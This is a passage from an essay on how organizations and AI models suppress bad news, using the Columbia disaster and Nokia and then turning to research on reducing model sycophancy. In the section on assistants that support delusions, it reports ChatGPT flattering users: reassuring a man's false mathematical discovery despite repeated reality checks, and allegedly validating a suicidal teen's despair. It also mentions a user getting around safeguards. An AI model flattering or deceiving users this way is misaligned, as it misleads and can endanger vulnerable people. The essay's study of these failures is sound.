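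On 22 January, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the images, but she didn't ask the engineers who were assessing the damage. The managers knew of no requirement, and NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

Those engineers took the decision as a refusal of their own request. They learned that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need", but they couldn't prove a need without images to show how bad the damage was. Rodney Rocha, one of the team's two leaders, wrote an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He mentioned the posters around NASA that read, "If it's not safe, say so". He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to bypass the chain of command.

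On 24 January, the engineers presented their analysis to Don McCormack, who ran the mission's engineering support room. The room was so full that some people stood in the hallway. The presenters stressed that they didn't know where the foam had hit and that they had used a computer model far outside its tested range. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the briefing took 40 minutes, and an hour later Ham's team spent three minutes on the subject.

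McCormack told Ham's team that there was "a lot of uncertainty", but also that the analysis showed no danger to the flight. "It would be a turnaround issue only?" Ham asked, meaning repairs after landing. "Right," McCormack said. The official minutes didn't mention the foam.

The engineers' slides had already softened the message. The heading on one referred to the "conservatism" of the test data, suggesting that the model erred on the side of safety. Only the last line gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches and the volume used in the tests as 3. By those figures, the foam was 640 times larger than anything the engineers had used to check the model, although the board later put the figure at 400. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, suggested a heading saying that the data showed the "irrelevance" of the models.

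### The engineers didn't know either

The engineers had concluded that their analysis, limited as it was, did not show a danger to the flight. On 27 January, another manager asked Rocha and several colleagues whether they agreed with that conclusion, and all of them did. So managers were not simply refusing to listen to engineers who knew Columbia was doomed.

If Ham had heard the full 40-minute briefing, she would have heard the same conclusion with much more doubt. But she might not have learned that the engineers still wanted images, because they had considered a slide about that and dropped it.

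Managers also favoured an opinion that suited them. They relied on an expert in the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, who told them any damage would be a maintenance matter. He wasn't an expert on the reinforced panels along the front edge of the wing, which the foam might have hit instead, and the managers didn't ask for a second opinion.

Good news also reached more people than bad news elsewhere at NASA. An engineer at the agency's Langley centre simulated landings with two flat tyres, in case the foam had damaged the landing gear. He shared his favourable results widely but sent the worst results only to his managers and a few other engineers.

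Greater candour would most directly have changed the decision not to look at the wing. It is much less certain that it would have saved the crew. NASA later studied what might have been possible, and Spaceflight Now also republished that study from the board's report. In the study's timeline, the images are inconclusive, but astronauts find the damage on a spacewalk on the fifth day of the flight. Workers then prepare another shuttle, Atlantis, around the clock. They could have launched it by 10 February, five days before Columbia's crew would have run out of the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from their air. NASA called this rescue "challenging but feasible".

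The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *STS-107 In-Flight Options Assessment* (2003) says that the study assumed a quick decision "with no regard to risk". Spaceflight Now argues that a rescue had virtually no chance in practice, because managers had no proof of the damage by the third or fourth day and would have had to risk a second shuttle. The lack of proof is the weaker objection, because managers had turned down a chance to look for it. The risk to the second shuttle is more serious, because its tank could also have shed foam.

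### Nokia's phones were always nearly ready

Nokia employees softened bad news about the company's software for years. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) draws on 76 interviews with Nokia's managers and engineers and with outside experts to explain why Nokia's share of the smartphone market fell from 49% in 2007 to 34% in 2010 while Apple's rose from 3% to 16%.

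Nokia's top managers had good specifications for the iPhone about a year before its launch, and the chief executive pressed for touch screens at every executive meeting. They needed to know what middle managers knew, that Nokia's software couldn't support a rival phone on the promised schedule. Its main operating system, Symbian, was old and difficult to change, and the replacement, MeeGo, was years away.

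People often withheld bad news in review meetings. One middle manager thought a deadline was "insanely optimistic", but his heart raced at the thought of saying so, and he kept quiet. One unit hid a delay because it expected another unit to admit to a delay first, and it planned to ask for six extra weeks when that happened. Another manager remembered a supervisor telling staff to move the points on a chart to give a better impression to executives, who knew too little about software to notice.

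Managers had reasons to be afraid. The chairman was notorious for shouting at people, and another executive once pounded a table so hard that pieces of fruit flew off it. People who spoke frankly could also lose influence. A software manager who wouldn't promise the impossible lost some of his responsibilities, because "someone else always said yes". Top managers then gave more work to the people who made the promises and so had fewer frank people to hear from.

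According to one top manager, Nokia's phones were one or two years late, but people in meetings always said they were one or two months away, so executives never started improvements that would take six months. A six-month overhaul would quadruple the wait for a phone that seems two months away, but it might save time if the phone is really 18 months away.

If Nokia's leaders had received honest reports, they might have given developers time to rebuild Symbian, moved people from individual phone projects to MeeGo, or bought software from another company sooner. Nokia chose outside software in February 2011, when it formed an alliance with Microsoft under a new chief executive.

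Bad news didn't reach the lower ranks well either. Top managers feared that admitting Symbian's weakness would hurt sales and morale, so they played down the iPhone in public. Many middle managers believed that Nokia's phones were better, and one dismissed the iPhone because it didn't have 3G. Because they didn't see the danger, they had little reason to start a frightening argument with the boss about it.

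### Cases that begin with the ending

Nobody would have investigated Ham's meetings so closely if Columbia had landed safely. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence, and those shuttles had returned safely. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board tried to see the foam as NASA's staff had seen it at the time and acknowledged that some of the warnings looked strong only in retrospect.

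In a hypothetical example, managers dismiss 200 vague warnings, and one of the problems causes a plane crash. Investigators will find the dismissed warning behind that crash. Someone would also have to study the other 199 warnings, which did not lead to a crash, to learn how dangerous it is to dismiss them.

According to the board's report, when other faults, such as wiring malfunctions, had a clear link to losing a shuttle, NASA stopped launching, sometimes for months. Its managers could evidently act on definite bad news. They handled uncertain news much worse, and most early warnings are uncertain.

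The Nokia interviews took place between 2012 and 2014, when the outcome was already known, so former managers may have preferred to remember being frightened rather than being wrong. Vuori and Huy guarded against this by asking people at different levels about the same events and by checking their accounts against documents from the time, including a 2007 news article headlined "Fear is driving Nokians to unionize". They also sent their findings to 331 of Nokia's managers from that period and particularly invited disagreement. Only 37 replied, and 34 of them confirmed the main findings.

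Fear may not fully explain Nokia's decline, because the change in the market was evidently enough to hurt several established phone makers, whether or not their employees were frightened. Between 2007 and 2010, Nokia's share of all mobile phone sales fell from 38% to 29%, but Motorola's fell from 14% to 2% and Sony Ericsson's from 9% to 3%. Samsung did better after adopting Google's Android software. Apple's staff feared Steve Jobs too, but Vuori and Huy suggest that he knew the technology too well for them to mislead him.

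Fear probably made Nokia's software worse and delayed its change of course, but there is only weak evidence that candour would have saved its lead. Vuori and Huy don't claim that fear was the only cause of the decline.

### When an assistant supports a delusion

The most serious harms linked to sycophantic assistants happened in people's private lives. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. Hill and Freedman, two New York Times reporters, analysed the three-week conversation that August. Brooks had asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT had kept reassuring him. He gave up the belief after Google's Gemini told him the discovery was almost certainly not real.

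Brooks sued OpenAI that November in one of seven lawsuits that lawyers announced together, four of which concerned suicides. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had sued in August over his death by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his despair and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. If that is right, the assistant agreed too readily and also helped keep bad news from people who could have acted on it. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards.

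In another case, a Connecticut man killed his mother and himself in August 2025. He had earlier posted videos of conversations in which ChatGPT supported his belief that people were plotting against him. His mother's estate sued OpenAI that December.

Some of this is established. The deaths happened, and transcripts and videos show what ChatGPT told Brooks and the Connecticut man. OpenAI has admitted that its April 2025 update made ChatGPT validate users' doubts and urge impulsive actions, and that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

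The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's agreement caused the deaths and breakdowns, and that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite knowing the danger. A complaint presents only one side's case, and the lawyers who write it choose which messages to quote. Someone in a mental health crisis might also have come to harm if the assistant had been frank, or if they had not used one at all.

The New York Times investigation found nearly 50 people who had crises, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people, but many of them would have been ill anyway. Reporters and lawyers also start with the conversations that ended badly, as accident investigators start with accidents.

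Brooks's transcript is still strong evidence that an assistant can sustain a false belief for weeks while the user keeps asking whether it is true.

### Ten advisers or one

An assistant's reach may make its silence more dangerous than a finance manager's. Suppose the bakery owner shows her plan to ten people, each of whom has a 30% chance of staying silent about the March repayments. If their silences are independent, the chance that nobody mentions the loan is

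0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 in a million. Now suppose that she consults one AI model ten times instead, and that it misses the loan either in every conversation or in none. If it has a 30% chance of missing the loan, all ten consultations fail together 30% of the time. She is about 50,000 times as likely to hear nothing.

The example shows why asking the same source again is a poor check, but it exaggerates the difference between people and models, because people often stay silent together. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, 26 of the 34 people who had felt unable to raise an issue suggested that colleagues knew about it and were uncomfortable raising it too. At Nokia, managers openly discussed among themselves whether to tell their superiors about problems and decided not to.

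People can be less willing to raise a problem that many colleagues know about, because each person feels less responsible when someone else could speak up. Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) describes this effect in a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, and in experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. The effect remained when the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would do any good, so making employees less afraid may not be enough.

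In *The voice bystander effect*, Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) expected employees to stay silent most often when their colleagues are on good terms with managers, since each can then assume that someone better connected will mention the problem. The engineers who filled the hallway at NASA may have assumed something similar, although the investigation did not establish this.

The studies show that people become less willing to speak when more of them know about a problem, but their boss may still be more likely to hear about it. Suppose an employee who alone knows about the loan has a 70% chance of mentioning it. If ten employees know and decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks falls below 70% only when each person's chance is less than about 11%.

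A frightening workplace affects everyone at once, though. Suppose that employees stay silent 90% of the time in a quarter of companies and 10% of the time in the rest. The average is still 30%, but the chance that all ten stay silent is now

0.25 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.75 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.087

or about 9%.

Models are less uniform than the example assumes. Changing one word in a question can change how often they agree, and a model that misses the loan in one conversation may notice it in another. Suppose a model always misses one in five flaws, however the owner asks, and misses each of the others 12.5% of the time. It still misses 30% on average, but ten consultations about the same flaw now all miss it about 20% of the time.

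| Ten opinions, each with a 30% chance of missing the flaw | Chance that all ten miss it |
|---|---|
| Independent employees | 0.0006% |
| Employees who share a workplace climate | About 9% |
| One model with some permanent blind spots | About 20% |
| One model with fully shared errors | 30% |

The gap has shrunk from 50,000-fold to about twofold, and other invented numbers could reverse it. Nobody has measured the overlap for the same business plans, so we can't tell from the example whether ten colleagues are safer than ten conversations.

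Consulting another company's model helps if it has different blind spots, but it helps less if that model first reads the original model's praise. Gemini rejected Brooks's discovery when he described it from scratch. When the reporters had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude continue parts of his ChatGPT conversation, both responded much as ChatGPT had.

### Many small decisions and a few enormous ones

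Shared errors also matter when many people ask one question each. Suppose 1,000 bakery owners have the same flaw in their plans. If each has a separate finance manager who has a 30% chance of staying silent, about 300 owners will miss the problem. If they all rely on one model that has the same 30% chance of staying silent, and it either warns every owner or warns none, there is a 30% chance that all 1,000 will miss the problem and a 70% chance that none will.

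The average is 300 either way, so a shared error doesn't by itself increase the expected damage. But the bad outcome is worse if the failures compound. A bank that could absorb 300 failed bakery loans might not survive 1,000.

An assistant's wide use can increase the total damage from flattery if the people it flatters would otherwise have received frank advice or made a better decision alone. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025. If flattery led one in 100,000 of that many users each week to make a decision that cost $2,000, the losses would be $10 million a week, or about $520 million a year. None of the experiments on flattery and decisions was large enough to detect an effect that rare.

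In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a somewhat sycophantic chatbot made people slightly more accurate in tasks with right answers. If that holds for ordinary decisions, an assistant's useful advice could outweigh the harm from its flattery. Having more users magnifies the overall effect, whether good or bad, so we can't tell from the number of users whether an assistant does more harm than good.

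The stakes of each decision also differ greatly. Seven lives depended on the decisions of Ham's team, and a few Nokia executives controlled the work of thousands of people. An assistant's typical user is deciding something much smaller, although the Raine case shows that one person's decision can be a matter of life and death. An assistant that advises a chief executive may combine both dangers, because its other users are exposed to the same blind spots and she can make expensive decisions based on them.

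Other checks often prevent a bad decision from doing much damage, but they have to be independent, because several checks that all defer to the same managers provide little more protection than one. NASA had safety staff on the damage assessment team, in the engineering support room and on Ham's team, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they were largely silent in all three. Their organization depended on the shuttle programme for resources, and NASA's highest-ranking safety official deferred to the programme's managers about the images.

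The bakery owner may have better protection than an astronaut, because a bank will probably check her cash flow before lending her money. Someone discussing a private fear with an assistant late at night may have no such check. Brooks did ask a second assistant, but only after talking to the first for three weeks.

### The boss who asks a machine for candour

A leader whose employees fear her has a good reason to consult an AI assistant. It can't lose its job, and she can ask it a stupid question without embarrassment. At Nokia, where top managers knew little about software, an assistant could have explained why patching Symbian made each new phone harder to build.

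An assistant may find bad news if it is in the documents. The NASA slide contained both 1,920 and 3, and a model could have divided one by the other and flagged the result the slide reported as doubtful. It might not have, since agents miss many of the defects that researchers plant in files.

If employees keep bad news to themselves, the assistant can't supply it. Rocha, for example, never sent his email. The Nokia executives who saw the altered chart would have given an assistant the same chart, and it might have told them confidently that the phone was on schedule. A leader could then think she had checked her employees' reports when the assistant had only restated them in better prose.

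An assistant could still suggest what to ask. If the executive told it that a phone was two months away, and had also been two months away last spring, the assistant could recommend that she visit the developers and try the phone herself. This would be more useful than an opinion on the schedule, but only if she went and the developers felt able to answer.

The way a user asks a question also matters. McCormack could tell from Ham's question, "It would be a turnaround issue only?", which answer she expected. An assistant can pick up similar cues, for example if the user mentions that she has already settled on the plan.

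A leader might have an assistant search her employees' messages for problems they haven't reported. Nokia's experience suggests that they would become more careful about what they wrote. People there suspected that the company was monitoring their email, and one manager told Vuori and Huy that "no one was stupid enough" to write down what they really felt. If the bakery's finance manager learned that the owner's assistant read his messages, he might stop mentioning the loan even to his colleagues.

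## How far can organizations be made to hear bad news?

If reading employees' messages only leads them to write less, a boss who wants bad news has to make them more willing to bring it to her. Researchers have found ways to make employees feel safer and to change how teams behave. There is much less evidence that these methods bring more bad news to the people at the top, partly because few studies have measured that.

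### Supervisors who seem open

The simplest remedy is for supervisors to show that they want to hear about problems. *An approach-inhibition model of employee silence* (Morrison, See and Pan, 2015) examined whether this helps people who feel powerless at work, using a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries (described in Morrison and See, *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*). People who felt they had little power withheld more, but the effect was weaker when they saw their supervisor as open to input.

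Suppose, in an invented example, that employees who feel powerful withhold 20% of their concerns from a supervisor who isn't open to hearing them, and employees who feel powerless withhold 50%. With an open supervisor, those figures might fall to 15% and 25%. Both groups would speak up more, but the increase would be larger among those who feel powerless.

The surveys can't show that openness caused the candour, since employees may call a supervisor open because they already find her easy to talk to. Openness also depends on what employees see, and high rank can make a supervisor seem less open. The University of Maryland's business school, Maryland Smith (2008), reported that nurses were more likely to stay silent the higher their supervisor's status. Hospitals had been giving nurse-supervisors more authority so they could improve safety. Supervisors need authority to fix problems, but it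 may also make people less willing to report them.

### Six weeks of one-to-one meetings

Many companies try to build psychological safety, a team's shared belief that speaking up will not be punished. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, tested one way to do this in a randomized trial at Sandoz/Novartis, a pharmaceutical company. In September 2021 they divided about 1,000 teams into three groups.

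Managers in one group received emails asking them to meet one-on-one with each employee every week for six weeks. A one-page guide told them to put day-to-day work aside and ask what mattered to the employee, such as career hopes or work-life balance. A second group received the same emails with a guide to removing obstacles to employees' work. The remaining managers heard only that the company was studying meeting habits.

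Managers were free to ignore the emails, and many probably did. Calendar records from 138 teams suggest that teams with the personal guide held only about 0.3 to 0.4 more meetings per employee each month. The control group had started at 1.44 a month, so the average was still far from weekly.

Before and after the six weeks, employees rated on a 100-point scale how much they agreed that their team valued different perspectives and that they felt safe sharing feedback with colleagues. The combined score rose 1.82 points more in teams whose managers had the personal guide than in the control group. Teams started at about 83 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.7, so the gain was 0.16 standard deviations. That would move a team from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The guide to removing obstacles had less than half the effect, which could be due to chance.

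The teams that felt least safe gained most from the personal guide, which raised scores by 4.4 points in the bottom third of teams and 2.4 in the middle third. It had no clear effect in the top third, where scores were already above 90. The other guide helped only the middle third, by 3.0 points. Castro and colleagues suggest that talking about obstacles helps only after managers have built some trust. This is plausible, but each third contained fewer than 200 teams.

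The trial is less encouraging about bad news. In a separate survey, employees said whether they felt free to speak their minds in the company "without fear of negative consequences", and neither guide changed their answers. That question is closer to the finance manager's problem than the two about his team. Nobody counted the concerns employees raised. The main analysis also left out about half the teams, largely because too few members answered both surveys.

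The second survey also came soon after the six weeks ended, so the trial can't show whether the gain lasted. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Castro and colleagues report that the meetings worked particularly well for junior leaders. A company whose bad news stops near the top may therefore benefit less.

### Sharing criticism instead of asking for it

In *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant randomly assigned some leaders to ask their teams for feedback and others to share criticism they had already received. A year later, psychological safety was higher in teams whose leaders had shared criticism, but not in teams whose leaders had asked for feedback.

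The researchers interviewed leaders and employees two years after the experiment to find out why. Beasley explains in *Should you be forthcoming about your shortcomings?* that asking for feedback helped at first, but most leaders then became defensive or ignored what they heard. Leaders who shared criticism of themselves had publicly committed to keep doing so, and their employees began to open up in return. Sharing criticism did not make these leaders seem less competent, a result many executives fear.

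If the bakery owner asked her finance manager, "What do you think of my plan?", he would have to guess how she would take an honest answer. If she first told him that her accountant thought she always underestimated costs, and that she agreed, he would have some evidence that she would take it well. But he would also want to see whether she had changed her estimates.

This is the best evidence that a change in a leader's behaviour can have a lasting effect. But it only shows how safe people felt, and a team that feels safe may have more or less bad news to report.

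### Reports that nobody can trace

An anonymous channel lets employees avoid the boss they fear, but anonymity is hard to keep in a small team. If the owner received an unsigned note about the March repayments, she would know the finance manager had written it, because no one else had read the loan agreement.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried giving people a way to deny their own reports. Their phone survey reached 2,245 workers at two plants owned by a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. Of the workers they asked directly, 1.5% said their supervisor had physically harassed them, 1.8% reported sexual harassment and 9.9% reported threats. For the other workers, the survey system automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, so a worker whose "yes" leaked could blame the system.

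Reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, sexual harassment by 271% and threats by 45%. The company could still estimate how common the problem was. Suppose the system turns 20% of answers into complaints at random, and 24.8% of the final records are complaints. If *t* is the share of workers who meant to complain, then

0.20 + 0.80*t* = 0.248

so *t* is 0.06, or 6%.

Leaving out the names of workers' supervisors and production teams did not significantly increase reporting, and neither did friendly conversation before the questions. Real deniability seems to have mattered more than reassurance. The researchers didn't investigate individual complaints, so some of the extra reports could have been false, but workers had good reason to under-report when asked directly.

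With this method, a company can't punish a supervisor because of one record, since that record may be random. The method also works only for questions that someone has thought to ask. The owner could use it to find out whether staff were hiding problems from her, but she wouldn't learn from a "yes" that repayments started in March.

Ordinary channels can carry more detail, but employees may use them often and still report very little bad news. In a later review of 158 papers, Morrison describes a study in which employees with more access to formal channels, such as suggestion boxes, used them for helpful ideas but became more selective about raising anything that might disturb group harmony. Morrison also reports that raising a problem makes people more anxious, while making a suggestion makes them proud.

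### Making it part of the job

Airlines use crew resource management, a form of teamwork training, to teach crews to communicate and challenge one another, including the captain. Hospitals have adapted it for surgery. A nurse who interrupts a surgeon takes a social risk, but if the team always stops before the first cut to ask for concerns, she only has to answer a question.

*Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on behaviour and attitudes and a medium effect on knowledge. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) combined 20 studies in acute hospital care. In the hospital studies, the training improved behaviour by 1.25 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 89% of untrained people.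 It improved knowledge by 1.05 standard deviations and attitudes by only 0.22.

This effect on behaviour is far larger than the emails' effect on how safe people felt, though the two aren't directly comparable. The behaviour measured includes teamwork in general as well as speaking up. The small change in attitudes suggests that hospital staff can follow a new routine without first changing their minds about hierarchy. O'Dea and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether patients did better or the effects lasted.

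The strongest evidence on patients here comes from American veterans' hospitals. Neily, Mills and colleagues, in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, compared 74 hospitals that had joined a training programme with 34 that hadn't yet joined. Each hospital spent two months preparing, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. Afterwards, teams had to use checklists to brief before each operation and debrief after it, and trainers coached them by telephone for a year.

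Deaths within 30 days of surgery, adjusted for how risky the operations were, fell 18% in the trained hospitals, from 17 to 14 per 1,000 operations, and 7% in the others, from 15 to 14. Taken at face value, the difference means the programme prevented about two deaths per 1,000 operations.

But the trained hospitals started with a higher death rate than the others and ended at the same rate, so they may have had more room to improve. The programme's organizers also scheduled the training partly by when each hospital felt ready, which might have favoured well-run hospitals. Neily and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching similar hospitals, and the death rate still fell about 50% more with training. Each additional quarter in the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 procedures. A later analysis of the same programme found that complications had also improved, according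 to AHRQ PSNet's *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (2014).

I would be wrong to credit all of this to speaking up. 

A checklist can save a patient by reminding someone to order blood, even if everyone in the room already felt free to speak up. Neily and colleagues tested the whole program at once, so their results can't separate the effect of reminders from the effect of people feeling freer to speak. They also point out that an earlier evaluation of the World Health Organization's surgical checklist had no control group.

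A leader can also assign someone to argue against a plan, which protects the critic from seeming disloyal. This should work best when everyone has the facts but nobody wants to be the first to object. A colleague assigned to attack the bakery plan might say that four shops were too many, but he couldn't mention the loan terms if he had never seen them. Even the finance manager, if he took the role, could choose a safer objection. Experiments on assigned dissent have mostly tested whether groups make better decisions, not whether employees reveal what they know.

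### When people speak and nobody acts

Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety Voice and Safety Listening During Aviation Accidents*, analysed cockpit recordings from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Someone voiced a safety concern in all but two, but responses from the rest of the crew varied. CIRAS's *Are you listening really listening* gives the share of recordings in which nobody voiced a concern as 5%, which is higher but still small.

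This is consistent with the survey in which aircrew stayed silent half the time, since a pilot can voice one worry and withhold others. The recordings also come only from accidents, so they leave out warnings that a captain heeded in time to prevent one.

Being ignored also seems to discourage people from speaking up again. CIRAS reports that crew members spoke up less as an accident progressed, especially when others weren't listening, and more when someone acknowledged what they had said. It calls reporting channels a "hygiene factor", meaning that people need them in order to speak up but they may not be enough.

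Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, describe effective listeners as acting on a concern or working out what it means. They count token engagement, such as a merely polite reply, as ineffective, along with dismissal. Pandolfo (2025) studied 412 incidents in *Safety listening* and found that good listening helped teams regain an accurate picture of what was happening, which made the incidents less severe. Listening may also be easier in a mild incident, which could partly explain the link.

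*Speaking up as an extension of socio-cultural dynamics in hospital settings*, a study of seven hospitals, concludes that organizations encouraged staff to report abusive behaviour but left them powerless by failing to act on it. Such encouragement could do harm, because each ignored report gives colleagues another reason to keep quiet.

### Why change is slow

Employees learn from experience to stay silent. According to *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, an information systems worker became a "yes man" after he raised a concern about company policies. His employer told him to shut up and said he was becoming a troublemaker, and he couldn't risk losing his job. A new manager would have to undo this kind of lesson and might not know that employees had learned it.

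People can learn to keep quiet without being punished themselves. *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate* proposes that teams develop shared, taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky. If so, a new recruit could pick up the habit from colleagues who had never seen anyone punished, and one friendly speech from the boss would do little to change it.

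Fear and futility may also need different remedies. In research Morrison reviewed, including a six-month study, whether people spoke up depended most on whether they expected to make a difference, while whether they held things back depended most on how safe they felt. A boss who is kind but never acts on what people say would therefore solve only half the problem, as would one who acts but shouts at them. Morrison finds the research on leadership so fragmented that it is "unclear how to best advise organizational leaders."

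In a large company, every manager who relays bad news has to change. If the news must pass through three managers and each passes on 60% of it, about 22% reaches the top. If one of them passes on 90% instead, the share rises to only about 32%. If all three do, it reaches 73%. An executive who persuades one manager to change may notice hardly any difference and give up.

Reforms that work can also make a company look worse. Suppose employees notice 100 problems in a year and report 30 of them. After a year of reforms there are only 80 problems, but employees report 48 of them. The company has fewer problems and its leader knows about more of them, but all she sees is that reports have risen by 60%. If she pays managers bonuses for keeping reports low, they will soon bring the number back down by discouraging employees from reporting problems.

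Organizations often still pay and promote people for agreeing with their bosses, as in Prendergast's model of the yes-man. In the Sandoz/Novartis trial, managers held more meetings, but the trial didn't change who decided their employees' bonuses. According to Morrison's review, supervisors also give higher-status employees more credit for speaking up, even when lower-status employees do it more often, so junior employees can get less credit for taking a bigger risk.

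### The case for some filtering

A boss who heard about every problem would have no time to fix any of them. If the bakery's staff noticed 200 small problems a week and the owner spent five minutes on each, she would need almost 17 hours. She employs a finance manager partly so that she doesn't have to read every invoice. Staff who don't report a problem are therefore sometimes using good judgement, and a campaign to report everything could bury the important warnings.

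It is hard to tell a useful summary from suppression, since both leave things out. One test is whose interests led to the omission. A $40 overcharge isn't worth ten minutes of the owner's time, so the finance manager can rightly deal with it himself. A 10% chance that she can't make her loan repayments is worth far more than ten minutes, and if he leaves that out because he dreads the conversation, he is putting his own comfort ahead of her interests.

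Researchers can't see motives, so they look for other signs. Morrison's definition of silence covers only input that would be useful to someone who could act on it, which excludes most trivia. *Walking the Plank* describes a laboratory method that uses an artificial hazard and measures people's worry separately from what they say, so researchers can distinguish someone who was worried and kept quiet from someone who noticed nothing. Scrimpshire and colleagues count reports that deliberately obscure the "dirty details" as withholding, so a manager who mentions "some timing issues with the bank" could qualify.

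Company records are harder to interpret. The managers in Reitzig and Maciejovsky's study who sent fewer ideas upwards may have been blocking good ideas or sparing their superiors bad ones. To find out, researchers would have to ask independent judges to rate the ideas without knowing which ones managers had forwarded. For bad news, researchers could use the same test as for a chain of AI agents and check whether managers leave out more failures than equally important successes.

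The owner could run a rough version of this check herself by picking a report at random every few months, asking for the full file behind it and looking at what her finance manager had left out. She could go on trusting his summaries if the omissions were mostly small overcharges. If they included the loan agreement, she would need to ask why he hadn't mentioned it, and how she asked would affect what he told her next time.

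## How far can assistants be made to stop flattering?

The bakery owner can influence her finance manager only by changing what he expects to happen if he tells her about the loan. A developer can alter an assistant directly, by changing the examples and rewards it learns from, the written rules behind them, the numbers inside the finished model, or the instructions that come before each conversation. Users can also reword their requests. Researchers have reduced sycophancy in all of these ways, but they mostly tested single replies, and some of the methods also made models worse at accepting corrections.

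### Training a model to consider the other person

Flattering advice about a quarrel often ignores the other person in it. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method designed to correct this. A model reads a user's account of a conflict and picks three people the user's actions could affect. If a researcher asks whether to let AI write their conference reviews, for example, the three might be the papers' authors, the conference organizer who relies on the reviews, and the researcher's partner. The model writes ten responses, and a frozen copy of it judges whether the user and each of the three people could accept each one. Training favours the responses that everyone could accept over those that anyone would veto.

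The researchers trained four fairly small open models and evaluated them with tests like those Cheng and colleagues used to compare models with people. The table shows the main results. The ideal score in every row is zero.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Advice requests: gap between the model's endorsement rate and people's | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Statements of harmful intent: endorsement rate | 34.4% | 3.4% |
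| Disputes where Reddit blamed the user: model excused the user | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Disputes told from both sides: model excused both people | 62.9% | 26.6% |

These are big improvements, but the trained model still excused about a third of the users whom Reddit had blamed. The researchers also trained a separate version for each test, on material similar to that in the test, so the results don't show that a model trained on quarrels would be franker about a business plan. Oddly, the training also made some models answer as one of the people in the story and describe their own hurt feelings, which took another round of training to fix.

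The trained model also blamed more users whom Reddit had considered blameless. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how often users are at fault. Suppose 1,000 people describe a dispute and half of them are at fault. Training would cut the number wrongly excused from 375 to about 170, so the model would make fewer mistakes overall unless its rate of blaming innocent users rose by more than 41 percentage points. If only 200 are at fault, the number wrongly excused would fall by about 82, and a rise of just over 10 points in the rate of blame among the other 800 would cancel the gain.

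A model that avoids taking sides can still flatter. The researchers trained one to prefer neutral responses, and it took a clear position on fewer than 1% of the statements of harmful intent. But when a user wrote that he didn't really love his girlfriend and had cheated on her, the model told him that his feelings were valid and didn't mention the cheating. An endorsement rate leaves out neutral replies, so it would miss almost all flattery of this kind.

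### Examples that teach the wrong lesson

Training can encourage sycophancy even when every example is correct. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic problems in which the user gave the right answer and the model confirmed it. After training, the model confirmed wrong answers too, because agreeing had always been correct in the training examples.

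If the examples include only users who are wrong, however, a model may learn to contradict everyone. To prevent this, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) paired each fact with one user who was right about it and one who was wrong, and rewarded the model for agreeing with the first and correcting the second.

Developers can also adjust the reward signal. Shapira and colleagues, who proved how preference training amplifies sycophancy, devised a way to prevent the increase. Their method finds the model closest to what ordinary preference training would produce, choosing only from models that are no more sycophantic than the starting one. It can't remove sycophancy the starting model already had, which made up most of the sycophancy in the open models that Yang and colleagues studied.

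### From a written rule to a changed model

When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in April 2025, its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy. A written rule has little effect unless developers train models to follow it and test whether they do.

Anthropic has described how it used its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, to reduce Claude's flattery. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used automated tools to examine about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, compared with 9% when they didn't.

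The researchers focused on relationships, which accounted for the most sycophantic conversations. They wrote artificial scenarios in which users pushed back in ways the researchers had seen, such as by criticizing Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail. Claude gave two responses to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against the constitution.

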